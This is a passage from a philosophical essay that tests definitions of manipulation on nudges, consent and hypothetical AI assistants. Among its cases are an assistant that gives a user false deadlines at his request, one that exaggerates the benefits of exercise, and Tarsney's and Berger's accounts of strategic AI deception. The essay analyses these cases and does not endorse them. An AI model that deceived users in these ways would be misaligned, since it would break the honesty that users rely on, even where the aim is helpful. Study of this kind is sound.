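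Other judges disagreed. Earlier in 2012, the Sixth Circuit had upheld the law's general requirement for pictures, reasoning that a picture can convey facts, as an illustration in a medical textbook does. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a later set of images was factual even though it might provoke emotion.

The judges in Washington separated emotion from fact roughly as the loose reading of bypassing does. Brewer and colleagues' trial reasonably answers the judges' complaint about evidence. But the later analysis found that the pictures worked through aversion and hardly at all through beliefs, which supports the judges' description of what the images do. The courts that disagreed had the better view of pictures, since a horrible photograph of a lung can still be factual. But those courts didn't need to decide how much fear is appropriate, and a factual picture could produce too much.

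### How much fear or pity is fitting?

On the trickery account, whether using the photograph is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes. If a health official approves it because she believes smokers are less frightened than they should be, she isn't manipulating them. Noggle gives a parallel example, in which someone vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. If the official thought smokers were already frightened enough and wanted to terrify them anyway, using the same photograph would be manipulative.

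On the norm-deviation account, someone has to judge whether the fear fits the facts. It is hard to argue that a little more fear of smoking in general is out of place, since Evans and colleagues put the deaths smoking causes in the United States at about 480,000 a year. Individual pictures are harder to judge. Critics had complained that some of the proposed images showed rare diseases, and Brewer and colleagues chose four that largely avoided this problem. An accurate photograph of a rare cancer could leave smokers far more worried about that cancer than they should be, and perhaps less worried about heart disease.

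On Evans and colleagues' scale, people felt worse at 5.30 than at 4.52, but the trials can't establish how bad they should have felt. Noggle himself observes that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

One way around this is to test for consistency. If two activities are equally dangerous, a person who fears one should fear the other about as much. Small and colleagues apply a similar standard to charity. They say there is no correct amount to give, so they can't call donors too generous to Rokia or too stingy to everyone else. The only bias they claim to have found is that people care inconsistently.

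People can make the two reactions consistent by changing either one. The lesson about identified victims made people nearly consistent by reducing gifts to Rokia and leaving the other gifts roughly unchanged. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness," the researchers wrote. The lesson improved people's pity if the norm is consistency. But if people should feel for every hungry child what they felt for Rokia, the lesson made their pity worse, and the original letter had brought them closer to what they should feel.

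The letter inaccurately said that any money the reader donated would go to Rokia. The donations went to Save the Children. A donor who believed the letter on this point had a false belief, which is enough to make the letter manipulative on the norm-deviation account, whether or not her pity was appropriate. To be strictly true, the appeal would have to say that Rokia was one of the children the charity helps, and it might then raise a different amount.

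### A belief that overshoots

Beliefs about risk should be easier to judge than fear, because there is a true figure to compare them with. In this invented example, Marek is a smoker with a 10% chance of developing a certain disease. He thinks his chance is 4% before he sees the photograph on his packet and 15% afterwards, which is closer to the true figure, but too high.

| How the norm for belief is measured | Before | After | Has the photograph made things worse? |
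|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the figure is exactly right | Wrong | Wrong | No change |
| Distance from the truth | 6 points | 5 points | No |
| Distance from the truth, with overestimates counted double | 6 points | 10 points | Yes |
| Whether the figure is within 5 points of the truth | No | Yes | No |
| Whether it leads him to the right decision about a scan worth having only above 12% | Yes | No | Yes |

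The scan in the last row has risks of its own, so someone with a 10% chance of the disease is better off without it. Marek would have rightly refused it before, though only because he underestimated the danger of the disease, and now he will have it. If the scan were worth having at any chance above 8%, he would have been wrong to refuse it before and would be right to accept it now.

The definition of norm deviation also needs a decision that isn't in the table. If an influence is manipulative whenever it gives someone a faulty belief, the photograph manipulated Marek, because 15% is wrong. If it must make his belief less accurate than before, as Noggle's "further short" would suggest, the photograph didn't manipulate him, at least when accuracy is measured by simple distance from the correct 10%. A strict critic might instead compare the photograph with a milder one that would have led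 Marek to exactly 10%, which would mean the actual photograph made his estimate 5 points less accurate. This is again the problem of choosing a baseline, here between Marek's earlier belief and the belief another picture would have given him.

Suppose the official who chose the photograph knows that the true figure is 10%. If she wanted him to believe 10% and misjudged the photograph's effect, she didn't act manipulatively on the trickery account. If she thought he believed 4% and wanted him to believe 15%, she overshot on purpose, as Smith did with Jones's anger, and under Noggle's footnote she might not count as manipulative. A specification meant to rule out well-intended exaggeration would have to drop the footnote.

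The photograph can also make some viewers more accurate and others less. Suppose it adds 11 points to everyone's estimate, and that 70% of smokers start at 4% and the other 30% start at 12%. The larger group's error falls from 6 points to 5, while the smaller group's rises from 2 to 13. Most smokers are now more accurate, but the average error has risen from 4.8 points to 7.4. A verifier would need to know whether to count people or average their errors before reaching a verdict.

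Even then, the test covers only beliefs. In Brewer and colleagues' trial, the smokers' fear rose while their estimates of the risk stayed about the same. A verifier who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the pictures had no effect, good or bad. Checking the fear would require a standard for the right amount of fear, as 10% is the standard for Marek's belief.

### Choosing which truths to tell

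Lena is nervous about flying. Her brother Tom wants her to share a long drive with him, so he tells her about three recent plane crashes. He gets every detail right, but he doesn't mention that, say, 30 million flights landed safely in the same period. Lena becomes more frightened and agrees to drive.

Tom's influence is open if Lena realises that he is trying to talk her out of flying, but his intent is hidden if he pretends to be passing on the news. She deliberates in either case, since she thinks about the crashes and bases her decision on them, so the conversation is manipulative on the bypassing-reason account only if her fear counts as something outside deliberation.

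The trickery account is better suited to this case because of Noggle's norm for attention. Tom is manipulating Lena if he knows that the safe flights matter and hopes she won't think of them, but not if he is terrified of flying himself and believes the crashes are what she needs to know. On the norm-deviation account, the verdict depends on whether Lena now gives the crashes more weight than they deserve, and she almost certainly does. But the same three stories might lead a maintenance engineer who had grown careless to start giving crashes the weight they deserve.

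A true statement can also mislead by being irrelevant. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her about the layoffs because he knows she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jill already knew about them, and nothing Jack says is false, but he uses her anxiety about her job to influence an unrelated decision.

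A rule against false statements would permit what Tom and Jack do. A rule that required speakers to give every relevant fact would forbid what Tom does, but nobody could follow it. Even a nutrition label is selective, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. Adding true information can also make a message less believable. When Evans and colleagues added a sentence about the risk from every cigarette to their picture warnings, smokers' belief in the warnings fell from 6.51 to 5.99 out of 7.

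A narrower rule might require anyone who describes a vivid case to say how common such cases are. Tom would have to tell Lena that there were three crashes in about 30 million flights. A verifier could check whether he did, and the figure would probably help her.

The equivalent for Rokia's letter would be to say how many other children are hungry. Small and colleagues tried this with another 159 people. Those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38 on average, those who saw only the figures gave $1.14, and those who saw both gave $1.43, about 40% less than for Rokia's story alone. A verifier could confirm that the charity had included the figures, but would still need a norm for how much pity is appropriate to decide whether the figures had corrected the donors' feelings or dulled them.

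## Nudges the person has chosen or approves

Some of the donors who read about Rokia knew how such appeals work, but none of them had asked for one. Amara, by contrast, chooses her own nudge. She buys things late at night that she doesn't want in the morning, so she sets her shopping app to make her wait ten minutes before any purchase after 11 p.m. It seems odd to call this manipulation, but none of the four definitions mentions the target's approval. Her approval can therefore change a verdict only by changing something they do mention, such as what she knows.

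Amara could approve of a nudge in several ways:

- She nudges herself, for instance by deleting her saved card details so that buying takes longer.
- She asks someone else to nudge her, as she did with the app.
- She approves of such nudges in general, and tells a pollster that all shopping apps should have a delay.
- She approves afterwards. The app has been slowing her purchases since January without telling her, she finds out in June, and she is glad.

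She may be thinking mainly of other people when she talks to the pollster. By the time she finds out in June, she can no longer refuse what happened in January.

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, want governments to teach people how nudges work so that they can rearrange their own surroundings. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread could keep it in the fridge, where it hardens and takes a while to become spreadable. To nudge yourself, you have to know that something around you affects your behaviour and how to change it. Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the usual worry about autonomy, because no outsider is bypassing your deliberation.

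They acknowledge that nobody has tested their examples. They looked up 14 studies of moving food to change what people eat and found that none of the researchers had told participants about the change. The studies therefore don't show whether fruit at eye level works on the person who put it there.

### A clock set ten minutes fast

Ines keeps missing her bus, so on Sunday she sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast. On Thursday she sees 8:00 and rushes out, though it is only 7:50. The economist Thomas Schelling called such devices "little tricks we play on ourselves".

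If manipulation requires two people, Ines can't manipulate herself. But we can still treat Ines on Sunday as the influencer and Ines on Thursday as the target, to see what difference her approval makes.

On Sunday she knows what the clock will do, how and why, but on Thursday she isn't thinking about any of that. The condition for hidden influence, H(x), therefore also depends on time and should be written H(x, t).

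If t is Sunday, the influence isn't hidden. If t is Thursday morning, whether it is hidden depends on how easily she could remember setting the clock. She probably could after four days, but if she had set it two years ago and forgotten, the influence would be hidden even though she arranged it herself. We could make the definition stricter by requiring her to be aware of the influence as it acts, but then she would subtract the ten minutes and the clock would no longer hurry her.

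On the bypassing-reason account, it matters how the clock makes her hurry. If the sight of 8:00 gives her a jolt and she grabs her coat without thinking, the clock has bypassed her conscious reasoning. Her having set it herself doesn't change this, because who arranged the influence isn't part of the fixed-deliberation test. If she thinks, "It's eight and the bus leaves at quarter past, so I should go," the clock has worked through her deliberation by giving her a false premise, like the leaflet full of lies in the cafeteria.

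On the trickery account, the clock is manipulative if on Sunday she was trying to give herself a false belief about the time, but not if she expected to remember the ten minutes and only wanted a reminder to hurry. On the norm-deviation account, it is manipulative whenever she actually believes the wrong time, even for a few seconds.

### A false deadline, made to order

Daniel finishes everything at the last minute. In March he tells his software assistant, "Sometimes tell me a report is due two days before it really is, and don't tell me which ones." In May the assistant tells him that a report due on Friday is due on Wednesday. He believes it and finishes on Wednesday.

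In March, Daniel knew how and why the assistant would mislead him, but in May he doesn't know that this particular date is false. The covert-influence account therefore has to specify when his awareness is assessed, and whether knowing about a plan counts as knowing about each influence that results from it. It also has to specify whether checking the funder's website, which gives the real date, counts as finding out "easily".

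Daniel plans his week carefully around the date the assistant gave him, so on the fixed-deliberation test it hasn't bypassed his reasoning. On the trickery account it has manipulated him, at least if software can regard a belief as false, because it has the right date on record and is trying to make him believe another one. It is lying because of his request, but Wednesday is still the wrong date. The lie is also manipulation on the norm-deviation account, because his belief is false.

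Noggle's norm for belief is truth, so a defender of the trickery account would depart from it by replying that a belief isn't faulty for Daniel if he asked for it and it helps him. If usefulness were enough, the man who frightened his friend off cigarettes with a story about government mind control wouldn't be manipulating him either.

The result changes if Daniel remembers his request and so knows that the assistant moves half of his deadlines. When it says "Wednesday", he should think there is an even chance that the report is due on Friday. If finishing early is 1 unit of trouble and missing a deadline is 10, waiting until Friday carries an expected 5 units, so he should still finish by Wednesday. The arrangement then works without giving him a false belief about the odds, so it isn't manipulative on that ground under the norm-deviation account.

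### Signing up in advance

The best-known nudge that people sign up for is the pension plan in Thaler and Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), in which employees commit in advance to putting part of each future pay rise into their pension. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and 80% of members stayed through the fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, members' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6%. Since these people chose to join, the increase doesn't show how the plan would affect everyone else.

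The plan relies on the same mechanisms as many defaults. Benartzi and Thaler (2013) explain in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* that members save only part of each pay rise, so they never see their pay fall and don't feel the saving as a loss. They also stay in until they reach a limit or opt out, so inertia keeps them saving.

On the loose reading of bypassing, then, the plan is manipulative even though its members agreed to it. Suppose 80 out of 100 members stay through the fourth rise, but only 50 (an invented figure) would have stayed if they had to sign a new form every year. If everyone had thought about saving the same way under both arrangements, inertia would account for the other 30. Their original signatures don't remove that effect. On the trickery account, the plan isn't manipulative if the employer thinks its staff should save more and tells them the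 truth about the plan.

Many employees seem to need such help. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey at a large American employer, in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. However, an employee who wants to save more doesn't necessarily want her employer to use her inertia to make that happen.

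People who commit themselves in advance may also change their minds at the crucial moment. Reijula and Hertwig retell the story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said later. When he heard the song, he begged them to untie him, but they followed his earlier orders. In Schelling's more recent example, pregnant women ask hospital staff not to keep nitrous oxide in the delivery room, because they expect to want it during labour.

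Restraining someone with rope goes well beyond nudging, but Amara's app faces a milder version of the same conflict. At 11:30 p.m. she tells it to remove the delay. If it obeys at once, the delay won't protect her on the nights when she most wants to shop. If it refuses, it ignores her current instruction in favor of her earlier one. A specification that mentions her approval has to state which instruction counts. It could let her remove the delay starting the next day, so tonight's purchase would still be subject to the ten-minute wait she originally chose.

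### Do people want to be nudged?

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) says they use this phrase in two ways. Sometimes it refers to what people would choose with full information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control, and sometimes to a preference that people actually have but fail to act on. For example, Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts because his dinner guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that these guests wanted the nudge but doubts such cases are common.

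Sugden imagines Jane, who is seriously overweight and usually chooses cream cake over fruit in the cafeteria, despite knowing what dieticians advise. A questionnaire offers her eight explanations. She admits in only one of them that she had resolved not to eat cake and couldn't resist. In others she says that she enjoys rich food and doesn't much want to live to a great age, that experts keep changing their advice, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. He guesses that most people would prefer explanations like these. Jane's reasoning may be poor, but if she accepts one of these explanations, we can't say that she wants the cafeteria's manager to steer her towards the fruit.

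In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) tested this guess by asking roughly 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small. Of these, 70% said they did, though only 15% agreed strongly, and 22% said they didn't. He also cited surveys in which strong majorities in six countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, supported nudges towards healthy living.

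In his reply, Sugden objected that almost any lapse in any area of life would count as an issue of self-control. Sunstein also began his question by saying that many people believe they have such an issue, and that opening is itself a nudge. People in the majorities may support a nudge because they think it is good for others, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. The evidence on this is mixed. Sugden points out that Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers found the same level of approval whether they described a nudge's effects on "people" or on "you", while James Cornwell and David Krantz reported conflicting findings.

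Sugden would prefer to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting company whose 2.7 million online customers could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts each week, or roughly 0.1% of the total. Even if nobody pressed the button twice, only about 6% of customers would have used it in a year.

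This is far below the 78% who joined Thaler and Benartzi's pension plan, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the betting customers may have had no problem with gambling, and some of those who did may have avoided the button for that reason. People who joined the pension plan also gave up nothing until their next pay rise, while those who pressed the button immediately had to stop doing something they enjoyed. This suggests that people's willingness to commit depends heavily on what they have to give up and when. A national majority in favour of nudging is therefore weak evidence that Amara would agree to a particular delay.

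### Approval caused by the nudge

A nudge can also change what people want and so cause them to approve of the nudge. Fabian and Dold (2022) note in *Agentic preferences* that several critics see this as a serious obstacle to nudging.

Sunstein gives the example of Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it and stresses how much he could lose without it, so he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation and stresses how much he could lose by having it, so he declines. Thomas is content with his choice in both worlds, so the doctor can't use his approval to decide which advice to give.

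A company that surveys its users has the same problem. Suppose it gives half of them a ten-minute delay and the other half one-tap buying, and 90% of each group later say they like what they have. The company can't tell from the survey which version is better for them, or whether either is manipulative.

Sunstein accepts that approval doesn't settle these cases, but replies that it still rules out nudges people dislike afterwards. To choose between the remaining options, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly or finding out what well-informed people usually pick when they have to make an active choice. He concedes that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls that the hero of Orwell's *1984* loves Big Brother at the end.

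Sugden doubts that Thomas's approval would be stable. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. A test of approval "afterwards" must therefore specify when he is asked, because his answer may change. Sunstein (2020) later argued in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. If the same standard applied to approval, Thomas's might not count, but someone would have to decide how much bias is too much.

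The difficulty is greatest when a decision changes someone's whole outlook. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people facing such decisions might end up happy either way, so their own judgement doesn't determine a single answer. Pettigrew (2022) tries to repair the test in *Nudging for changing selves*. His version concerns whether a government nudge is legitimate, and a manipulative nudge could still pass it. But his examples show why approval is a poor guide even when it is sincere.

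In his "Happy Parent" case, a man prefers to remain childless but knows that he would love being a parent if he adopted. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will be glad it did. Requiring his approval beforehand as well would block this nudge, but it would allow one in the "Unhappy Parent" case, where a man slightly prefers to adopt. If he does, he will still prefer parenthood to childlessness, but he will value his life far less than if he had stayed childless.

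Pettigrew's solution is to average how much a person values each life before the decision and how much they value it afterwards. In the table, the man's present values count three times as much as his future ones.

| | Staying childless | Being a parent, as he values it now | Being a parent, as he would value it after adopting | Being a parent, weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | 38 |
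| Unhappy Parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | 99 |

Staying childless would leave his values unchanged, so its score needs no averaging. Adoption scores higher in the first case, by 38 to 12, and lower in the second, by 99 to 120. Pettigrew requires the nudge to pass such a comparison both before and after it happens.

This test gives little protection to the happy parent's present wishes. With these numbers, adoption scores higher whenever his future values get more than one-thirtieth of the total weight. Pettigrew accepts that the nudge can then be legitimate, even though the man currently prefers to stay childless.

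The weights are also hard to discover, and many people have never settled on any. Pettigrew thinks a government should not exploit this uncertainty to shape what people want, because governments have too much power over people's lives. He would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would have set weights that favour it. An app that many people use every day might raise a similar concern, and its developer would rarely have such evidence.

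### Should consent cancel the verdict?

One way to let Amara have her delay is to add a consent clause to whichever definition we use. Let C(c) be true if the target consented to the influence c. The new definition is then

M′(c) = M(c) and not C(c).

Robert Goodin proposed a similar test for manipulation in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends on whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the target's "putative will". Daniel's false deadline is deceptive but not against his will, so it isn't manipulation under this test. But "putative" means presumed, so an influencer could pass the test by making a plausible guess about what someone wants, without asking her.

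M′ forbids less than M. How much it lets through depends on what counts as consent:

- If approval afterwards counts, a system can pass by changing what its users want.
- If a general agreement counts, a user who ticks "do whatever keeps me healthy" has agreed to lies, threats to her self-esteem and exaggerated fears.
- If the way the system obtained consent doesn't matter, a chatbot can nag Nadia every morning until she agrees to let it manipulate her.

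A narrower clause could require the target to consent to the particular method before the influence begins. She would also have to give that consent without being manipulated into it, and be able to withdraw it. Amara's request to the app would meet these conditions, but her answer to the pollster and her approval in June would not.

The requirement that nobody manipulated her into consenting makes the definition refer to manipulation twice. This need not be circular, because the requirement covers only influences that came before the consent. A verifier could start with the first conversation and work forwards. But the verifier would still need a definition of M to check how the system obtained each consent, so the clause doesn't remove the need to choose between the four accounts.

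Consent is hard to withdraw when the method is deception. Suppose Daniel becomes suspicious and asks, "Is it really due on Wednesday?" If the assistant says yes, he can't decide whether to accept this lie, because he doesn't know it is one. If it admits the truth, he can withdraw, but the trick no longer works. The specification could require an honest answer to any direct question, so that Daniel would be agreeing to be fooled only until he asks.

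The alternative is to leave consent out of the definition and treat it as something that can make manipulation acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by suggesting that playing on an audience's emotions in a drama, or misdirecting an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves it.

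This separates what counts as manipulation from whether it is wrong. A product would then be required to "never manipulate anyone without consent". That rule permits exactly the same behaviour as a ban on M′, but the developer of Daniel's assistant could no longer call the assistant non-manipulative just because Daniel had asked for the lie.

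## Influence toward a goal the person already has

Daniel asked his assistant for false deadlines, but many people who want to change their behaviour never say how far others may go to help them. Tonya, for example, has decided to leave her abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and she hasn't asked Irving to manipulate her into keeping to her decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to ask whether such manipulation is wrong, so it simply stipulates that the tactic is manipulative and doesn't say what Irving does. Whether the four accounts agree depends on the tactic. He might do any of these things:

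- He shows Tonya photographs of her injuries and says he wants her to remember why she left.
- He tells her that her partner has already moved another woman in, which he knows is false.
- He says he will end their friendship if she goes back, and he means it.

In the second case, Farah wants to get fit but keeps putting off her first run. Her software assistant tells her, "You'll have more energy within three days," although its sources suggest about four weeks (a figure invented for this example). She believes it and goes running that evening.

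### Where the goal makes a difference

| Influence | Covert-influence account | Bypassing-reason account | Trickery account | Norm-deviation account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Not manipulative | Depends on whether fear counts as deliberation | Not manipulative if Irving thinks the fear is fitting | Not manipulative if the fear is fitting |
| Lie about the partner | Manipulative if the target must know how the influence works | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
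| Threat to end the friendship | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if Irving thinks the friendship deserves that much weight | Not manipulative if she gives the friendship the weight it deserves |
| Exaggerated benefit of exercise | Manipulative if the target must know how the influence works | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if software can regard a claim as false | Manipulative |

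Both lies work through deliberation, as Daniel's false deadline did, so they are not manipulative under the bypassing-reason account. Tonya's and Farah's goals affect neither that verdict nor whether the influence is hidden.

The goal does matter under Noggle's norm that a desire should match what the person believes she has most reason to do. Suppose the partner's sister sends Tonya genuine photographs of a happy holiday. If Tonya still believes she should stay away, the pictures strengthen a desire she thinks she shouldn't act on. Sending them is manipulative on the norm-deviation account, and also on the trickery account if the sister knows what Tonya believes. Irving's photographs weaken the same desire. Dunstan explains that Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling", which brings someone closer to the norms without giving her an argument. If both sets of photographs are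 equally open and work on her in the same way, they get the same verdict on the covert-influence and bypassing-reason accounts.

Temptation can change what people believe as well as what they want. If Tonya now believes that going back is best, the holiday photographs strengthen the desire that matches her belief, while Irving's photographs work against it. A specification would have to define the standard as either her original decision or her present belief. Amara's shopping delay raised the same problem, but she had at least left an instruction.

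On the covert-influence account, even true information that serves a person's own goal can be manipulative. Susser and his colleagues describe a heavy drinker who settles down for an evening with whisky and the internet. His friends know he will look at social media, so they share articles about the dangers of drinking. He reads them and stops drinking for the night. Susser and his colleagues call this manipulation because the friends secretly redirected his decision. Dunstan replies that the articles were sincere and that the drinker weighed his wish to be healthy against his wish to drink, so nobody tricked him.

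### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill's definition counts only errors that typically harm the target's interests or are likely to in the present context, so it tends to exclude the two lies that are manipulative on the trickery account. Tonya is almost certainly better off away from her partner, and Farah is probably better off running. Neither lie is manipulative by this definition unless errors like theirs usually harm people.

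Dunstan challenges the clause by changing Barnhill's example of the president who needs motivating. In the new version, the adviser falsely tells the president that his opponent went to Princeton. The belief still serves the president's interests, and he might thank her for it later, but she has lied to him.

A person's goal can also differ from their self-interest. Suppose a man decides to give a kidney to a stranger but starts to waver, so a friend exaggerates how quickly donors recover. The lie helps him carry out his decision, but donating is probably against his self-interest, so the clause doesn't exempt the lie. A developer who wanted to exempt influence that helps users reach their own goals would need a different clause.

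### Renzo's objection to helpful manipulation

Renzo holds that manipulators use another person's ability to reason to serve their own ends. Irving seems to be a counterexample, since he is serving Tonya's end. Renzo answers, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that someone who manipulates you into reaching your goal has adopted your happiness as his own end. But the manipulator still doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your goals. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, where "my end" is that you get what you were pursuing.

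The reply is that Tonya has already chosen, so Irving seems to be supporting her autonomous decision against a passing temptation. The encyclopedia adds that helping her without manipulation would still have been better. One explanation is that he reduces her autonomy that evening but increases it overall, though this won't satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

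Renzo's argument is more convincing about how Tonya pursues her goal than about whether she does. Her decision to leave didn't give her friends permission to lie to her. Whether Irving is imposing an end may also depend on what he would do if she calmly told him she had changed her mind. If he would stop, he is serving her decision, but if he would carry on lying, he is serving his own. He might say the same things tonight in either case. With software, a tester can rerun the conversation with a user who changes her mind and see whether the assistant stops.

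Renzo's argument is about why manipulation is wrong, so it doesn't settle whether Irving's photographs are manipulative. His definition is more helpful, because it counts getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason as manipulation. Farah has good reasons to run, but she went out that evening for a benefit that won't arrive in three days. The photographs, by contrast, remind Tonya of one of her actual reasons for leaving.

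### Tarsney's outcome test

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges an influence by its effects. He wanted a definition strict enough to cover misleading truths, and one that people could apply without knowing what an AI system believes or intends. He also wanted to measure people's choices against what they themselves would endorse. A system that aimed instead at objectively good choices might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to people who care too little about their health. Tarsney objects that developers or regulators would then be deciding what is good for everyone else.

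Tarsney's standard is what a person would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. In these conditions, she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is. She may still misunderstand the information or reason badly. Tarsney avoids assuming perfect knowledge and rationality because nobody can observe what people would choose with them, whereas researchers can give people information and time and see what they choose.

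He then defines two faults in a statement:

- **Deceptive:** it tends to take the listener's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions.
- **Manipulative:** it tends to take her behaviour in a choice further from the behaviour she would endorse in those conditions.

A fully informed Farah "endorses" a choice if she judges it appropriate for the actual Farah's situation, even if she wouldn't make that choice herself. For instance, she wouldn't need to look up a training plan, but she might think that the actual Farah should.

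Tarsney suggests comparing what the person would choose if the speaker didn't intervene with what the speaker's statement tends to make her choose. The statement is manipulative if, in semi-ideal conditions, she would regard the second choice as worse than the first.

Farah would have stayed at home (O) without the assistant's message, but with it she ran (O′). If she would still prefer to run after seeing all the evidence and having a week to think, the message is not manipulative about that choice. It is still deceptive about how soon she will have more energy, because it moved her estimate from, say, three weeks to three days, when the evidence would have led her to four weeks. Tarsney wants to guard against both faults, so a system that met his whole standard wouldn't send the message, though one designed to avoid only manipulation, in his sense, could.

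Tarsney's own example concerns short-sighted people, and he says we would intuitively call the exaggeration manipulative. On his definition, that depends on why they are short-sighted. The exaggeration manipulates them into running if they would still prefer to stay on the sofa after seeing the evidence and thinking it over, but not if they would change their minds.

The verdict also depends on which choice we examine. Suppose that without the message Farah would have started running next month and kept going. With the message, she starts tonight, feels no better after ten days and gives up for good. The message led her to run tonight, which she would endorse, but away from running in the long term, which she would also endorse.

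The verdict also depends on how we measure the difference. Suppose she would endorse three runs a week, would otherwise do none, and does seven because of the message. The message is manipulative if we measure distance from what she would endorse, because she goes from three runs too few to four too many. It isn't manipulative on the simple comparison of O and O′ if she would regard seven runs as better than none.

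If a chatbot took Irving's place, its lie about the partner would be deceptive but probably not manipulative. The photographs and the threat would be neither, as long as they left Tonya's beliefs accurate and she would endorse staying away. A system could therefore frighten users or threaten to withdraw its friendship without being deceptive or manipulative, as long as it told the truth and led them towards choices they would endorse. This gap is bigger than the one in Farah's case, because a ban on deception doesn't close it.

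Tarsney ignores the method of influence partly because of familiar objections to the bypassing-reason and covert-influence accounts, such as the objection that people often follow trustworthy advice without deliberating. But Tonya might reasonably object to being frightened or threatened even if she was glad she stayed away, and the outcome test can't account for that.

A person may also decide autonomously and still not endorse the decision in semi-ideal conditions. Tonya might read every relevant record, think for a month and still want to go back. The photographs would then be manipulative because they kept her from a choice she would endorse, however unwise it was.

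Patricia Greenspan describes people who don't yet share the influencer's goal but would if they understood the whole situation. Explaining it to them beforehand would destroy their motivation. Her example is a teacher who interests students in an academic field by feigning uncritical enthusiasm and ignoring problems that might put beginners off. This isn't manipulation on Tarsney's test if the students would endorse studying the subject, but it is on the trickery account, at least if the teacher regards the problems as relevant and wants the students to overlook them.

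### Sincere advice with a bad result

Tarsney's test can also count honest advice as manipulative. In an invented case, Owen asks his assistant whether to take up running or cycling after an ankle operation. It recommends running, gives good evidence and mentions every drawback in its sources. Without this advice, he would have chosen cycling. A hospital's public register, which the assistant hasn't seen, shows that people who have had this operation often injure themselves running. If Owen had seen the register, he would have endorsed cycling.

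The assistant hid nothing it knew, Owen thought its argument through, and the assistant told him nothing it believed to be false. The advice therefore isn't manipulative on the covert-influence, bypassing-reason or trickery accounts. It is manipulative on Tarsney's test if it tends to have this effect, and on the norm-deviation account if it left Owen with the false belief that running suits him.

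"Tends to" generalises over a group of people or situations, so a specification would have to define which group counts. If the advice leads 95 out of 100 users to a choice they would endorse, but only 20 out of 100 users with Owen's operation, it would be manipulative for people like Owen but not for users in general.

Tarsney could accept the verdict on Owen's assistant, since he is willing to call AI behaviour deceptive or manipulative even when we wouldn't call the same behaviour that in a human. That makes sense for a safety standard, because Owen can injure himself whatever his assistant intended. But it makes a developer responsible for everything relevant on the public internet.

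In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 reply to Tarsney, Berger objects to judging AI systems by their effects alone. Berger criticises Tarsney's definition of deception, not his definition of manipulation. Berger argues that the deception definition groups simple, less dangerous cases with strategic deception and gives researchers little guidance on which internal mechanisms to look for.

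Under Berger's alternative, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes a belief that is false and that the system believes to be false, and if it acts as it does because it wants the person to hold that belief and expects its behaviour to produce it. "Believes" and "wants" here refer to any internal states that guide behaviour in the right way, and even a thermostat has very limited versions of them.

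Farah's assistant meets this definition if it believes the three-day claim is false and states it to get her to believe it. An assistant that had copied the claim from an unreliable website would not meet it, though both are deceptive on Tarsney's definition. The same objection applies to his account of manipulation, because it treats Owen's honest assistant the same as one that recommends running in order to sell shoes, if both have the same effect on him.

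Tarsney argues that a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. But he accepts that a system that intends to deceive may deceive in a wider range of circumstances. That possibility supports looking inside the system when a proof has to cover conversations nobody has tested.

### Measuring what people would endorse

Tarsney suggests testing a system by comparing people's baseline choices, their choices after exposure to its output, and the choices they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Researchers would repeat this with many people and many kinds of choice.

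Suppose a researcher randomly divides people like Farah into three equal groups. The first group gets no message, and 30% start running. The second gets the exaggerated message, and 55% start running. The third studies the evidence and takes a week to think, after which 70% endorse running. The message seems to help, but the averages don't show who changed their behaviour. The table is based on the assumption that everyone who runs without the message would endorse running.

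| | Run and would endorse it | Run but would not endorse it | Don't run but would endorse running | Don't run and would not endorse it | Doing what they would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Message, best case | 55% | 0% | 15% | 30% | 85% |
| Message, worst case | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0% | 25% |

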